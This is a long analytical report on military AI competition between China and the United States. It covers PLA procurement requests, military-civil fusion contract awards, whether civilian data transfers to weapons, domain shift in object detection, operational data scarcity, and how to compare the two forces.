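The PLA wanted decision-support systems at every level of command. Some would search news and social media to predict unrest or international crises. Others would combine reports from many sensors and pass targets to weapons. Most of the targeting requests were for finding, identifying and tracking targets, and a few were for assessing damage after a strike. The PLA was mainly trying to speed up the observing and interpreting stages of the decision cycle.

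Many requests addressed American strengths. The PLA wanted to track ships by combining data from different sensors and to recognise submarines by their sound, both of which would matter in a war over Taiwan. It also sought software to calculate satellites' orbits and interfere with their signals. One request was for a library of deepfake material (realistic fake images, video or sound) in at least ten languages. A more routine request, for base security, included over 1,000 cameras, over 250 drones and more than 130 pairs of translation glasses.

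Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons, but the PLA may still be buying autonomous ones. The researchers left most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles for later studies, and the PLA has traditionally bought its major weapons directly from state firms.

Their findings are hard to check. They did not count requests by purpose, because many were vague or had several purposes, so "many" and "few" rest on their judgement. They also withheld references to individual documents, which are sensitive and no longer online. Some of the wording is ambiguous. The Chinese term for "target detection", for example, can also mean ordinary object detection, such as finding a cat in a photograph.

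Most requests had small budgets, and many had deadlines of only three to six months. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA is experimenting widely and expects some projects to fail. That is plausible, although a short deadline can also mean that the PLA is buying something ordinary that already exists. They also conclude that the United States should reform its own purchasing and experiment faster. That conclusion needs evidence that the Chinese method produces better equipment, and they acknowledge that they don't know how well any of the equipment works. The Pentagon's Replicator programme also had an urgent deadline, and most of its drones were late.

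### Military-civil fusion and the firms that won contracts

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of making civilian technology, firms and research serve the military. It reversed the emphasis of Deng Xiaoping's policy, which from 1978 encouraged military manufacturers to make civilian goods, both to help the economy and to make the manufacturers more efficient. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it central to his defence policy. Xi wants the PLA to draw on the whole economy and make its traditional suppliers compete with newer ones. Chinese officials now use the phrase less in public, but the aim seems unchanged.

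Contract awards give some idea of whether China's military-civil fusion policy works. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, collected 2,857 notices of AI-related awards from 2023 and 2024. They identified 1,560 winners and looked closely at the 338 that had won at least twice. They classed a company as a "nontraditional vendor" if it did not report state ownership. The table shows how the money was divided among those 338, counting only awards whose notices gave a value.

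| Type of supplier | Number | Total value | Share of value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned firms | 40 | $242.9 million | 63% | $747,340 |
| Newer suppliers (nontraditional vendors) | 243 | $100.8 million | 26% | $170,048 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | $43.4 million | 11% | $161,438 |

Newer suppliers won the most contracts, 764, but state firms won most of the money. An analyst can therefore use the same data to argue that military-civil fusion has transformed Chinese procurement or that it has changed little. Contract value is probably the better guide to who builds the important systems, while the number of contracts is probably the better guide to how widely the PLA is looking for ideas.

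Both shares are uncertain. The researchers did not classify organisations that won only one contract, which together received roughly another $150 million. If all of that money went to newer suppliers, the state firms' share would fall to about 45 per cent. More than a third of the awards to research bodies had no published value, so the research bodies' share may be understated.

The distinction between state and private firms is also unclear. Sichuan Tengden, classed as a newer supplier, sold the PLA Rocket Force a medium-sized combat drone, the TB-001. This is one of the first known cases of a firm outside the state sector supplying a complete weapon system. But Tengden's founder had been a deputy director of a state aircraft-design institute, and two regional governments invested heavily in the company. Military-civil fusion worked in this case, but partly by moving expertise and money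 from the state to a new company.

Most of the newer suppliers are small. About 85 per cent had less than $10 million in registered capital, the sum that shareholders have committed to invest. Two-thirds were founded after 2010, when Beijing was encouraging private firms to enter defence. China's technology industry was also growing quickly then, so the policy may have contributed less than the timing suggests. Many tenders require a bidder to have operated for at least three years, which excludes the youngest firms.

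McFaul and colleagues argue that state firms face real competition, because all three groups won a similar share of the contracts they bid for, between 61 and 63 per cent. This is weak evidence because each notice names no more than three bidders. The comparison also covers only organisations that had won at least twice, so it would exclude a start-up that bid 30 times and always lost.

Universities did applied work as well as basic research. Harbin Engineering University won a contract for a model that reassigns tasks within a swarm of underwater drones. Northwestern Polytechnical University received about $167,000 for a decision system that combines human and machine control. These contracts show that the PLA is paying for work on autonomy, but sums like these buy prototypes and software rather than an autonomous force.

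The awards with published values totalled $535.5 million over two years, which averages less than a thousandth of a $300 billion defence budget per year. Either the PLA spends very little on AI or, more likely, most of its AI spending is missing from these notices. The number of awards rose by about 20 per cent between the last eight months of 2023 and the same months of 2024, but secret spending could have grown faster or slower.

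### Whether distrust of officers favours machines

The PLA has criticised some of its officers as unable to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected, failings it calls the "five incapables". Some analysts expect an army with this problem to hand decisions to machines. Others, including Kania in 2017, expect leaders who insist on central control to be reluctant to give that control to software.

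Probasco and colleagues lean towards the first view. Their summary presents decision software as the PLA's way of making up for weak officers, but later they write only that the PLA "may be particularly interested" for this reason. They quote no tender that gives this reason. Pollpeter and Kerrigan looked for the same argument in the 52 articles they studied and did not find it. Its absence is significant because the PLA had already been willing to criticise its officers openly. By 2023, though, some *PLA Daily* authors thought AI might become better than most commanders.

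The PLA's published requests fit a desire for tighter central control better than a desire to replace officers' judgement with machines. To tighten control, the PLA would ask for tools that bring more information to headquarters and let a few people direct many units. One request was for software to help operational commanders plan their response to major events, and another was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft or drones at once over distances of more than 200 miles. If the PLA wanted to replace its officers' judgement, it might instead ask for software that issues orders without approval.

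But central control on this scale also requires autonomy. If a commander spent ten seconds on each of 80 aircraft, one round of orders would take more than 13 minutes. Software would have to decide much of what each aircraft did between orders. Distrust of junior officers could therefore lead the PLA to keep the main decisions at the top and automate many of those below. Most writers in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's survey envisioned much the same arrangement.

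Procurement requests can't show how much human judgement would remain. Tenders for decision-support software rarely specify whether an officer may reject its advice, or what happens to an officer who does so and is wrong. In an army that punishes mistakes, officers may accept the software's advice to protect their careers, so they would still be involved in decisions but would add little judgement of their own.

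Jamming would test the PLA's preferences more severely. Headquarters can control distant units only while its links work, and Bresnick's experts doubted that the links would keep working. If they failed, the PLA would have to rely on junior officers, machines or plans made in advance. Exercises in which units lose contact with headquarters would be better evidence of which it would choose than more tenders for planning software.

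### Rivals who read each other

Mirror-imaging, or assuming that a rival thinks as you do, is an easy mistake to make when each side borrows the other's ideas, as the theorists of machine-speed battle did. PLA authors also write about American experimental aircraft, and some of the articles Bresnick read were entirely about how other armed forces, mostly the US military, had developed AI. American analysts then read these authors to find out what China intends.

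Analysts in Washington can mistake an American idea for evidence of a Chinese plan when Chinese publications repeat it. If a Chinese newspaper repeats an American officer's prediction that swarms will overwhelm warships, an analyst who cites both the newspaper and the officer is relying on a single guess.

Mistakes can spread in the same way. One Chinese author, citing unnamed media reports, wrote that American forces had used a brain-control weapon in 2007 to make many Iraqi insurgents surrender, and that Russia had a "zombie gun" that could control people's thoughts. There is no credible evidence that either weapon exists, but readers who believed the claims would have a reason to seek similar weapons.

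Each side also tends to think it is behind. Most of the Chinese writers Bresnick reviewed believed that the United States led in military AI, while American officials and industry leaders feared that China would overtake them. Both sides cannot be behind in the same capability, but experts in each country know their own side's failures in detail and see mostly the other side's announcements. A gap is also a good argument for a larger budget in both countries.

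Not all of this borrowing encourages a race. In 2020 John Allen, who helped develop the hyperwar theory, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, wrote an article calling for some degree of human control over autonomous weapons. Fu also wanted official talks between the US and Chinese governments.

The Chinese authors' doubts may also be borrowed, since Takagi noticed that the PLA's warnings about AI closely resemble American ones. A general complaint that AI is a "black box" could appear in almost any country's journals, so it is weak evidence about the PLA. The complaint about paper records at the Dalian Naval Academy is much better evidence, because its authors were describing their own navy and could not have found it in American doctrine.

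## Studies of whether civilian data gives a military advantage

Many people outside the PLA regard data as China's greatest strength in AI, though PLA engineers complain that they lack usable military data. Machine learning needs examples, and China's 1.4 billion people produce many of them by using their phones to shop, pay and travel. If those examples were useful for weapons, China might build a better AI-enabled force than the United States even with worse chips.

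### The case for a Chinese data advantage

Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once ran Google's business in China, compared data to oil and called China "the new Saudi Arabia" in a passage that CSET quotes in *Messier than Oil* (2020). He was still making the argument in October 2020, when he said that China "has more data than anyone else", according to McGregor's *COVID gave China an edge in A.I. battle against the U.S.* (2020).

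The argument that China has a data advantage rests on more than its large population. Cameras in Chinese streets and stations record how people and vehicles move. Chinese workers also charge less to label data, for instance by drawing boxes around the vehicles in thousands of photographs so that software learns to recognize them. Beijing can get data from companies more easily than Washington can, and its policy of military-civil fusion is meant to pass the benefits to the PLA. Ryseff (2020) reported in *The United States Can Only Achieve AI Dominance with Its Allies* that Chinese AI experts expected the country's population and lax privacy controls to give it a durable advantage.

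The Congressional Research Service repeated an estimate from Kania's 2017 report that China would hold 30 per cent of the world's data by 2030. The arithmetic is plausible. Axios (2019) reported that the world's data would grow fivefold between 2018 and 2025, or about 26 per cent a year, and that China's was growing 3 per cent faster. If that means 3 percentage points a year, China's share would rise from 23 per cent, the figure given by Sun (2025), to 30 per cent in about eleven years. But the estimate counts all data by size, so an hour of video from an empty car park counts as much as an equally large file of radar recordings from a warship.

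In August 2026, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a more careful version of the claim in *The People's Republic of Data*. The commission argues that the leading AI developers have largely used up the public text on the web, so it no longer gives anyone much of an advantage. The scarce data is now in factory records, private databases and readings from machines that are not connected to the internet. China has set up markets and accounting rules for this kind of data. Companies such as Baidu employ thousands of people in labelling centres, and officials grade a data set as "AI-ready" if it needs little preparation and measurably improves a model.

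The commission also found that much Chinese data is of low quality and that private firms hesitate to join the state's scheme. Official exchanges handled about 20 per cent of data transactions in 2024, up from under 5 per cent in 2021. China's data agency reported more than 500 petabytes of high-quality data sets by September 2025 (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), but that figure measures only size. The commission believes Beijing also wants data to strengthen its military, but that intention would not show that factory records are suitable for use in weapons.

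### CSET's rebuttal

In 2020 CSET examined whether greater access to commercial data would help China develop AI-enabled weapons faster than the United States. Its researchers rejected the total amount of data a country holds as a measure, because a model has to be trained on data relevant to its task. Photographs of shoppers, for example, will not help software recognise a submarine by its sound. Jason Matheny, then CSET's director, said data was not "a general-purpose resource".

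MacroPolo's *Much Ado About Data* (2019) had already divided the supposed advantage into five dimensions and found China clearly ahead on only two.

| Dimension | Meaning | Who led in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | How many people the data covers | Neither: Chinese firms grew faster at home, but American firms had more users worldwide |
| Depth | How much of each person's life the data covers | China |
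| Quality | How accurate the data is, and whether software can read it | United States |
| Diversity | How many kinds of people the data covers | Mostly the United States |
| Access | How freely firms and officials can collect data in public places | China |

These ratings are one analyst's judgement, and TikTok has since given a Chinese company many more foreign users. Diversity is probably the most important of the five for an armed force, because it has to recognise foreign people and equipment. MacroPolo points out that a face-recognition program trained on a billion Chinese faces may struggle in Ethiopia or Norway. Gizmodo quotes Klon Kitchen of the American Enterprise Institute, who thinks that China leads in raw data collection but that its heavy-handed methods could bias the data and produce badly trained military models.

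CSET next argued that the country that first has data ready for experiments takes the lead in any application. Such data must be stored digitally, cleaned, labelled and prepared for training. Suppose one navy has a million hours of sonar recordings on unlabelled tapes and another has 5,000 hours in which experts have marked every submarine. The second navy can start training a model immediately. By this standard, the Dalian authors' complaint about paper records matters more than the number of Chinese phone users. But China's cheap labelling and its "AI-ready" grades could help it get ahead in tasks where it already has suitable recordings.

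The rebuttal depends most on CSET's claim that commercial data, and models trained on it, transfer poorly to combat. The Congressional Research Service explained, for example, that developers of civilian driverless vehicles can usually count on reliable GPS, thorough maps and live traffic and weather reports, while an army vehicle may have to cross rough ground with a poor map as an enemy jams its GPS. But the Service expected aircraft maintenance software to need only minor adjustments, because civilian and military engines wear out in much the same way.

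CSET also expected new methods to reduce the need for large real-world datasets, though in 2020 it was unclear whether armed forces could use those methods.

### How domain shift produces false alarms

Models transfer poorly mostly because of domain shift, a difference between the data they were trained on and the data they are used on. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of object detection research, distinguishes several causes of this shift. The images may change, for example when fog replaces clear weather or radar replaces an ordinary camera. The mix of objects may change, so that an object common in training is rare in use. The surroundings may also change, which matters because software recognises a car partly by the street around it.

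A modest loss of accuracy can do considerable harm. In an invented example, a drone films 10,000 vehicles, ten of which are missile launchers. In conditions like those it was trained on, the software detects 95 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other vehicles. In a new region with different roads and trucks, it detects 70 per cent and wrongly flags 5 per cent.

| | Familiar conditions | New conditions |
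|---|---|---|
| Launchers detected, on average | 9.5 | 7 |
| Other vehicles wrongly flagged | 100 | 500 |
| Total alerts | 109 | 507 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 9% | 1% |

The share of alerts that are correct is rp / (rp + f(1 − p)), where p is the share of vehicles that are launchers, r is the share of launchers detected and f is the share of other vehicles wrongly flagged. Because p is tiny, false alarms far outnumber real detections even when f is only 1 per cent.

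Test results can mislead a buyer if launchers are rarer in the field than in the test, even if the images are alike. If an engineer tests the same software on 10,000 vehicles, of which 1,000 are launchers, it will detect 950 of the launchers and wrongly flag 90 other vehicles, so 91 per cent of its alerts will be right. In the field, where launchers are a hundred times rarer, that figure drops to 9 per cent even though the software's error rates are the same.

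Software whose alerts are right 9 per cent of the time can still be very useful to an analyst, who has to check 109 vehicles instead of 10,000. At two minutes each, that takes less than four hours. In the new region, checking 507 alerts takes almost 17 hours, by which time a launcher may have moved, and the software has missed three of the ten launchers. If a second sensor were as accurate as the first in familiar conditions and made its mistakes independently, about 90 per cent of the vehicles flagged by both would be launchers, but a good decoy might fool both. An autonomous weapon that relied on the first sensor alone would be far worse than an analyst with the same software, because more than nine in ten of its attacks would hit the wrong vehicle.

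### Losses measured in tests

Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) at TNO, a Dutch research organisation that works for the defence ministry, measured a loss of this kind in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*. They trained software to tell apart 15 types of military vehicle, using only 24 photographs of each, and scored it from 0 to 100 on both naming a vehicle correctly and locating it precisely. The software scored 86.6 on ordinary photographs but only 56.8 on vehicles camouflaged with branches, nets or special covers. The difficulty was telling one type from another once leaves hid the turret or the tracks. Most of the test pictures were close-ups in which a person could still see the vehicle clearly, so a drone looking down from a kilometre away would have a harder task.

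Landmine detection is another military task with few training examples. In *SULAND_v2*, Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026) tested 35 versions of detection software on photographs of replica mines. Most of the photographs came from Italy, and the hardest test used photographs from the United States. The best score, on a scale of 0 to 1, was 0.908 on familiar ground and 0.799 on new ground. A different program scored best in each test, so a buyer who relied on the first test would not have chosen the best program for a new country. The paper also cites an earlier study in which accuracy fell from 99.3 per cent to 71.5 per cent when the software had not been trained on any data from the test site.

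The same study offers good evidence for CSET's emphasis on labelling. Lekhak and colleagues corrected the collection's missing, false and misplaced labels without adding any pictures. Scores for one family of detectors on familiar ground then rose by 15 to 20 percentage points. The answer key for new ground had the names of the two mine types swapped, and correcting this raised the average score by about 25 points without any change to the software. The original collection had therefore made domain shift look much worse than it was. A military that labels its data carelessly may train bad software, and may also reject good software because the test labels are wrong.

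These tests are small, and neither directly measured whether civilian data helps, but the Dutch result suggests that it can. Stein and colleagues used software that other engineers had already trained on huge public collections of everyday pictures. It could then learn each new type of military vehicle from 24 photographs. The civilian images had taught it about edges, wheels and shadows, which look much the same on a tank as on a tractor.

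### Civilian models in military use

Commercial models have transferred to military office and intelligence work better than CSET claimed. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil with Google's Gemini, a general-purpose model, and *From Data to Victory* (Goldman and Grossman, 2026) reports that Hegseth told all staff to start using it immediately. Staff also used Claude to help choose targets in Iran. The security company Recorded Future (2025) judges that the PLA and Chinese arms firms have very likely adapted foreign and Chinese language models for intelligence work. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, has described Chinese military versions of Llama, a model that Meta released for anyone to download.

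These models transfer to military use because much headquarters work resembles civilian work. An officer who summarises 40 reports needs the same skills as a lawyer who summarises 40 contracts. Finding a tank under a camouflage net has no civilian equivalent, so CSET's argument is still strong for tasks like that.

The success of general-purpose models does not show that China's stock of data is an advantage, though, because both countries' companies trained their models largely on the same open web. A PLA laboratory that starts with Llama benefits from an American company's data and engineering. China's private data would matter only if it produced models that rivals could not match with their own data. The commission's argument about factory and sensor records gives a reason to expect that in some industries, but there is no public example of a weapon that works better because of such data.

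It therefore helps to separate civilian data from civilian models and skills. A company can keep its data private, but anyone can use a model it publishes. The Dutch researchers improved their detector with Qwen, an image-editing model from the Chinese company Alibaba, so a Chinese model helped a NATO member recognise camouflaged vehicles. Skills are harder to share, and China has many engineers who know how to build drones, label pictures and fit software onto cheap chips. Software that keeps a small drone steady in the wind works just as well if the drone carries a grenade instead of a camera. China's large civilian AI industry is thus a military asset even if most of its customers' data is useless in war.

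### Learning from fewer examples

Engineers can now often adapt a general model with a small amount of military data. Defense One's *Don't Neglect 'Small-Data' AI* (2023) describes several ways to do this, including transfer learning, in which engineers use a model trained for one task as the starting point for another. In *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026), Stein and colleagues used as few as eight real photographs of each type of vehicle to adapt an image generator, which then produced more pictures for training the detector. They report that this improved detection meaningfully.

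Stein and colleagues used Qwen to add branches, nets or special covers to photographs of uncamouflaged vehicles. When these synthetic images made up a quarter of the training material, the detector's score on real camouflaged vehicles rose from 56.8 to 69.9, recovering about 44 per cent of the loss. Drawing black bars across the pictures instead raised it to 62.6, so part of the benefit came from training on partly hidden vehicles, even when the covering was unrealistic. Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, also found that generated images helped software detect vehicles from the air in places it had not been trained on.

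Qwen did well with branches and nets, which are common in ordinary photographs. It did badly with multi-spectral covers, which are designed to hide a vehicle from infrared and other sensors as well as from the eye. Its first synthetic pictures of these covers lowered the detector's score on vehicles hidden under them from 75.4 to 70.9. After the researchers adapted Qwen with 14 real photographs of such covers, the score rose to 76.5, and to 79.8 when they added more synthetic pictures. The 14 photographs helped more with this task than Qwen's vast collection of civilian data, but they only helped because Qwen had already been trained on that data.

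Synthetic data weakens the case for a Chinese advantage because a country with fewer records can generate some of what it lacks, and software can do much of the labelling that low-paid workers used to do. Stein and colleagues used a program to draw boxes around the vehicles in their generated pictures, then corrected its mistakes by hand. In some tasks, a simulator can replace civilian records entirely, as it did for the programs that learned to dogfight. But a simulator is limited by what its builders know, so if they have never recorded a Chinese jammer, their simulated version will be a guess.

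### Where civilian data helps directly

Civilian data can be useful without being adapted for military use when the target is a person. An intelligence officer who wants to recruit or blackmail an American official can use records of the official's debts, travel and medical history. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers, whom officials widely believed to be Chinese, had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people. In 2018 a map published by Strava, a fitness app, revealed the outlines of military bases where soldiers had been jogging.

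Lin (2026), in *Testimony Before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, described a Chinese system that turns bulk data into intelligence, coercion and better decisions in war. Joseph Lin heads the technology company Twenty Technologies and may gain if Congress takes the threat more seriously. But his account of how the data is useful is more convincing than the claim about weapons, because spies have always wanted personal information and AI makes it easier to search. For example, AI can match names across a billion stolen records, which would take clerks years.

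Data can also help with influence and cyber operations. For example, a propagandist who knows which Taiwanese voters fear conscription can write a different message for each group, and a hacker who knows which supplier maintains a port's computers, and who works there, can send a more believable email. Defense One (2021) reported that consumer data can help predict economic disruption and civil unrest, but judged that footage from China's street cameras would not give China a battlefield advantage over the United States.

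For these uses, China needs data about foreigners, which it gets from theft, purchase and apps that foreigners use. The size of its own population matters little, because a record of what 1.4 billion Chinese people buy does not help anyone find an American submariner or persuade a Taiwanese voter. Matthew Johnson argues in *China's Grand Strategy for Global Data Dominance* (2023) that Xi Jinping's government is building institutions to draw more of the world's data towards China. If he is right, the most useful American response would be to protect personal records, which has little to do with how fast the Pentagon buys autonomous weapons.

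Civilians can also supply data during a war. Ukrainians report Russian movements through a chatbot, and their phones are in places no army could cover with its own sensors. *DoD Must Embrace Crowdsourced Data to Maintain Battlefield Edge*, an article by the law firm Womble Bond Dickinson, argues that Pentagon rules make such sources hard to use by treating almost all operational data as intelligence. In an invasion of Taiwan, most of the people with phones near the landing beaches would be Taiwanese, so such data would probably favour the defender as long as the networks worked.

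### Why operational data is scarcer

Operational data comes from military sensors and units in operations, exercises or combat. It is scarce because wars are rare and enemies hide, and decoys make it hard to label. Goldman, a strategist at the National Security Agency (NSA), and Grossman, a data scientist at the University of Chicago, call the lack of large amounts of high-quality data on warfighting "a fundamental limitation". They contrast warfighting with computer programming, where models have improved quickly because examples are plentiful online and answers are fairly easy to check.

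They also argue that better data can make up for a smaller or older model. Aaron Estes, a former intelligence official who now works for a security company, makes a similar argument in The Cipher Brief. He thinks that once models are "good enough", the advantage moves to whoever has operational data, connects the models to command systems and puts them to use quickly.

In 2007, the NSA deployed a system called the Real Time Regional Gateway in Iraq. It combined intercepted communications with satellite images, material from raids and reports of enemy movements to help troops deal with roadside bombs. The data was valuable because it came from where the troops were fighting. By processing it in Iraq, the agency cut the time it took to get information to troops from days or weeks to hours or minutes.

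### The Pentagon's archive

Hegseth's January 2026 strategy lists combat data that "no other military can replicate" as an American advantage. The claim is probably true, since no other armed force has fought in so many countries over the past 25 years. But much of that data shows insurgents in Iraq, Afghanistan and Syria, who had no fighter jets or warships and little ability to jam American drones. Software trained on it could perform much worse against the PLA because of domain shift. Data from the 2026 campaign against Iran should be more useful, because Iran has missiles, air defences and a navy.

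The Pentagon also struggles to use the data it has. In 2020 General John Hyten, then the second most senior American officer, expected the Pentagon to need ten years to manage its data effectively. Work and Dougherty (2020), in *It's Time for the Pentagon to Take Data Principles More Seriously*, called that timetable "woefully inadequate". The Defense Innovation Board (2024), which advises the defence secretary, found that data was still in "vertical silos" and that access remained the main obstacle to using it.

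These delays take up much of analysts' time. An article in War on the Rocks estimates that a typical Pentagon analyst spends as much as 80 per cent of the working day finding, obtaining and cleaning data. Halving that would triple the time left for analysis without any new sensors. C4ISRNET (2021) published an account of a team whose data requests could take months, even when senior leaders made them. Offices treated data as a currency and were reluctant to share it, and some labelling companies tried to claim ownership of the data they had labelled.

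Contractors may hold back data too. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, doubts that the Pentagon can always get enough data from companies' proprietary systems to monitor how well those systems perform. Without a record of a system's mistakes, the Pentagon can't use those mistakes to train a better one.

Some caution about sharing data is justified, because an enemy who stole the training data could work out what the software looks for and design a disguise to defeat it. Putting all the data in a single archive would make it easier to search but also a better target for spies. But the need for secrecy doesn't justify the delays caused by incompatible formats and offices that don't answer requests.

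China also has trouble sharing data. NSDPI's *China's AI/ML Data Environment* (2025), a University of Virginia study, found that data silos and local protectionism were obstructing Beijing's plans. Provincial officials who treat data as a source of income have the same motive to withhold it as an American office that treats it as currency. A government can order people to share data, but ensuring that the data is complete, accurate and labelled is harder.

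### Ukraine's footage and China's peacetime data

Ukraine probably has more video from a current war between modern armies than any country except perhaps Russia. Oleksandr Dmitriev, the founder of OCHI, a Ukrainian system that gathers video from drone crews, told Reuters in December 2024 that it had collected two million hours since 2022. The footage shows real vehicles under real camouflage, often with the result of an attack, which no civilian camera could provide.

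Raw footage still needs labels. If a person needed ten hours to label each hour of video, labeling two million hours would take 10,000 people about a year. Software can now do much of this work, and engineers would not need every hour, since many show the same empty fields. Ukraine, which was not considered a data power before 2022, also shows how a small country can acquire more relevant data than a large one.

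However, one of the most useful kinds of autonomy in Ukraine needs little of this archive. Simple guidance software only has to follow the target the pilot has marked, which expensive weapons have done since the 1970s, according to Goldman and Grossman. A large archive matters more for software that has to find and identify targets by itself, which Ukrainian developers still find difficult.

Companies have also become more important in handling data from war. Taddeo, Kot and Nebe, of the Oxford Internet Institute, note that government defence agencies used to collect and manage most battlefield data. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes Palantir as a symbol of the new arrangement in Ukraine and notes that the company did not develop its software to meet a military order. American companies working in Ukraine gain experience with combat data that is difficult for Chinese companies to get,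 at least on the Ukrainian side.

Footage from Ukraine would be less useful in a war over Taiwan because it mostly shows Russian equipment in fields, woods and ruined towns, whereas the first task around Taiwan would be to find ships at sea. Footage also goes out of date. When Russian crews weld new cages onto their tanks, for example, last year's pictures become a slightly less accurate guide to what the tanks look like. A steady supply of new data from the right place can therefore be more useful than a larger archive.

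China lacks recent combat data, but it can collect other operational data. Its ships and aircraft operate around Taiwan almost every day and can record the radar signals, engine noise and movements of American, Japanese and Taiwanese forces. American forces can record Chinese forces in the same way, but China is closer and can keep more sensors there all year. These recordings cover the coast, weather and equipment that a war over Taiwan would involve, but they cannot show how an enemy behaves when it is trying to survive, since navies keep some radar modes and tactics secret until a war.

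According to the Congressional Research Service, some analysts see China's lack of combat experience as an advantage because the PLA can develop new ideas without habits from earlier campaigns. This may be true, but without combat the PLA would also find it harder to tell which new ideas are bad. Russia could help by sharing its footage from Ukraine, which would give Chinese engineers many examples of Western vehicles and drones under fire. This footage might improve PLA targeting software more than additional shopping records would.

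## Comparisons of forces and why they disagree

In April 2026, two news reports published five days apart seemed to disagree about whether China or the United States was ahead. C4ISRNET's *Outpaced by the US, China's military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* described China as behind in military AI. The New York Times' *The Escalating Global A.I. Arms Race* reported that Pentagon officials thought the American combat drone programme lagged China's.

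The two reports covered different things. The Pentagon officials reached their conclusion after a parade in Beijing on 3 September 2025, where China showed several drone models designed to fly alongside fighter jets. They were judging one class of aircraft, and the three unnamed officials who described the conclusion gave no figures. C4ISRNET relied on analysts' opinions about military AI as a whole and on a Modern War Institute article, which it summarised as giving the US armed forces a "commanding" lead.

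Captain Kyle Dotterrer, a research scientist at the Army Cyber Institute, wrote for the Modern War Institute that the United States had a commanding lead in "installed infrastructure and investment volume". He meant data centres and money, not armed forces, and he thought this lead was less decisive than it looked.

The United States can be ahead in data centres and behind in one kind of drone. C4ISRNET quoted Chen Yi-fan, a Taiwanese academic who believes China has taken the lead in drone swarms, and The New York Times concluded that it was unclear which country was furthest ahead overall.

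### Net assessment

Net assessment compares how two forces would perform against each other in a particular contest, instead of counting what each one owns. An analyst first specifies the place, the date and what each side wants, then works out how each side's weapons, tactics, supplies and allies would affect the other's. The Pentagon had an Office of Net Assessment for this work from 1973 until Hegseth ordered its closure in March 2025.

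An invented example shows why the method of comparison matters. One side has 10,000 attack drones and the other has 1,000, and they fight across a strait 130 kilometres wide. Only 5 per cent of the larger force's drones have the range to cross, and jamming stops half of those 500, so 250 reach their targets. All of the smaller force's drones can cross, and jamming stops 40 per cent of them, so 600 reach their targets. If the same two forces fought on land for a year, the larger one might well win.

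Robert Work, the former deputy defence secretary, warned in 2021 that China had a jammer for every American communication link. He said, in remarks quoted by DroneXL, that a single Chinese commander studies the whole American network and looks for ways to break it apart. A count of American drones would not measure the danger of such attacks.

The war with Iran is a recent example of how badly inputs such as spending can predict results. The United States spends more than 100 times as much on its military as Iran does, according to The New York Times' *The U.S. Military Was Losing Its Edge. After Iran, Everyone Knows It* (2026). American forces destroyed much of Iran's military in the first weeks. Yet by the end of April Iran controlled the Strait of Hormuz, and its missiles and drones still threatened American allies. Iran could close the strait with a small fraction of the money because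 doing so takes far fewer resources than winning an air war.

### American and Chinese figures side by side

The table gives recent figures for the measures that analysts use most. The last column is a judgement of how well each predicts success in war.

| Measure | United States | China | Link to fighting power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best AI models, March 2026 | Ahead by 2.7% in user ratings | Close behind | Weak |
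| AI computing power in a partial count, March 2025 | Equal to 850,000 Nvidia H100 chips | Equal to 110,000 | Weak |
| Data centres | More than 4,000 | About 400 | Very weak |
| Small drones a year | Army buys about 50,000 | Could probably build more than 8 million | Moderate, and stronger in a long war |
| Drones that fly with fighters | One model in production from March 2026 | Several models on parade in September 2025 | Weak until units have them |
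| Spending on military equipment, 2024 | About $152 billion | About $158 billion | Moderate |
| Training and experience | Recent combat, mostly against weaker opponents | No war since 1979 | Strong, but hard to measure |

The figures for models and computing power come from *US vs China*, a website that draws on Stanford University's AI Index and the research group Epoch AI. In early 2023, the gap between the two countries' best models was 17.5 to 31.6 per cent, depending on the test. The 2026 figure of 2.7 per cent comes from a site where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. If the best model's rating is about 1,500, that lead is about 40 points, and users would prefer the American answer roughly 56 times in 100. Companies in both countries have released stronger models since March.

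A small lead in AI models is weak evidence of a military lead because neither side has to use its best model. Dotterrer estimates that freely available models trail the leading ones by about three months, and the former intelligence official Aaron Estes told The Cipher Brief that a gap of that size could disappear quickly.

Counts of data centres are even less informative, since they ignore size and most of the buildings serve civilians. The Epoch AI count is better but covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's large clusters of AI chips. A drone also can't depend on a distant data centre if an enemy is jamming it, so Dotterrer thinks much military AI will have to run on small computers aboard ships, aircraft and vehicles. China has more than twice America's electricity generating capacity, which would help it run new data centres if it could get the chips.

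Drone output is a better measure because drones are used up quickly. Daniel Driscoll, the US Army secretary, told Reuters in November 2025 that the Army was buying about 50,000 drones a year and wanted at least a million over the next two to three years. He thought Russia and Ukraine were each making about four million a year and that China could probably make more than twice as many. DroneXL reported in December 2025 that Ukraine was using about 9,000 a day. At eight million a year, China could in principle supply almost 22,000 a day, more than twice that rate.

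This comparison overstates China's advantage because it sets what China could build against what one American service buys. A factory that makes camera drones would also need explosives to produce weapons, and the PLA would need trained crews and a way to get the drones to the battlefield. Even so, the gap is so large that the counting method probably doesn't explain all of it. In a long war of attrition, the difference in drone numbers might matter more than any difference in software.

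### Systems on display and systems in units

The September parade also included uncrewed ground vehicles and underwater drones, according to *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), an article in *Foreign Affairs*. A parade shows that a country has built at least one example of something that looks like a weapon, but not whether the software works, how many exist or whether any unit has learned to use them.

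Other Chinese displays have the same weakness. At the 2016 Zhuhai air show, a Chinese company flew 67 drones in unison but showed them attacking a missile launcher only in an animated film. In January 2026, state television showed one soldier supervising about 200 drones. This is better evidence than the animation because the drones did fly. But the broadcaster chose what to show, and nobody outside China knows how much the software decided or whether anyone tried to jam the drones.

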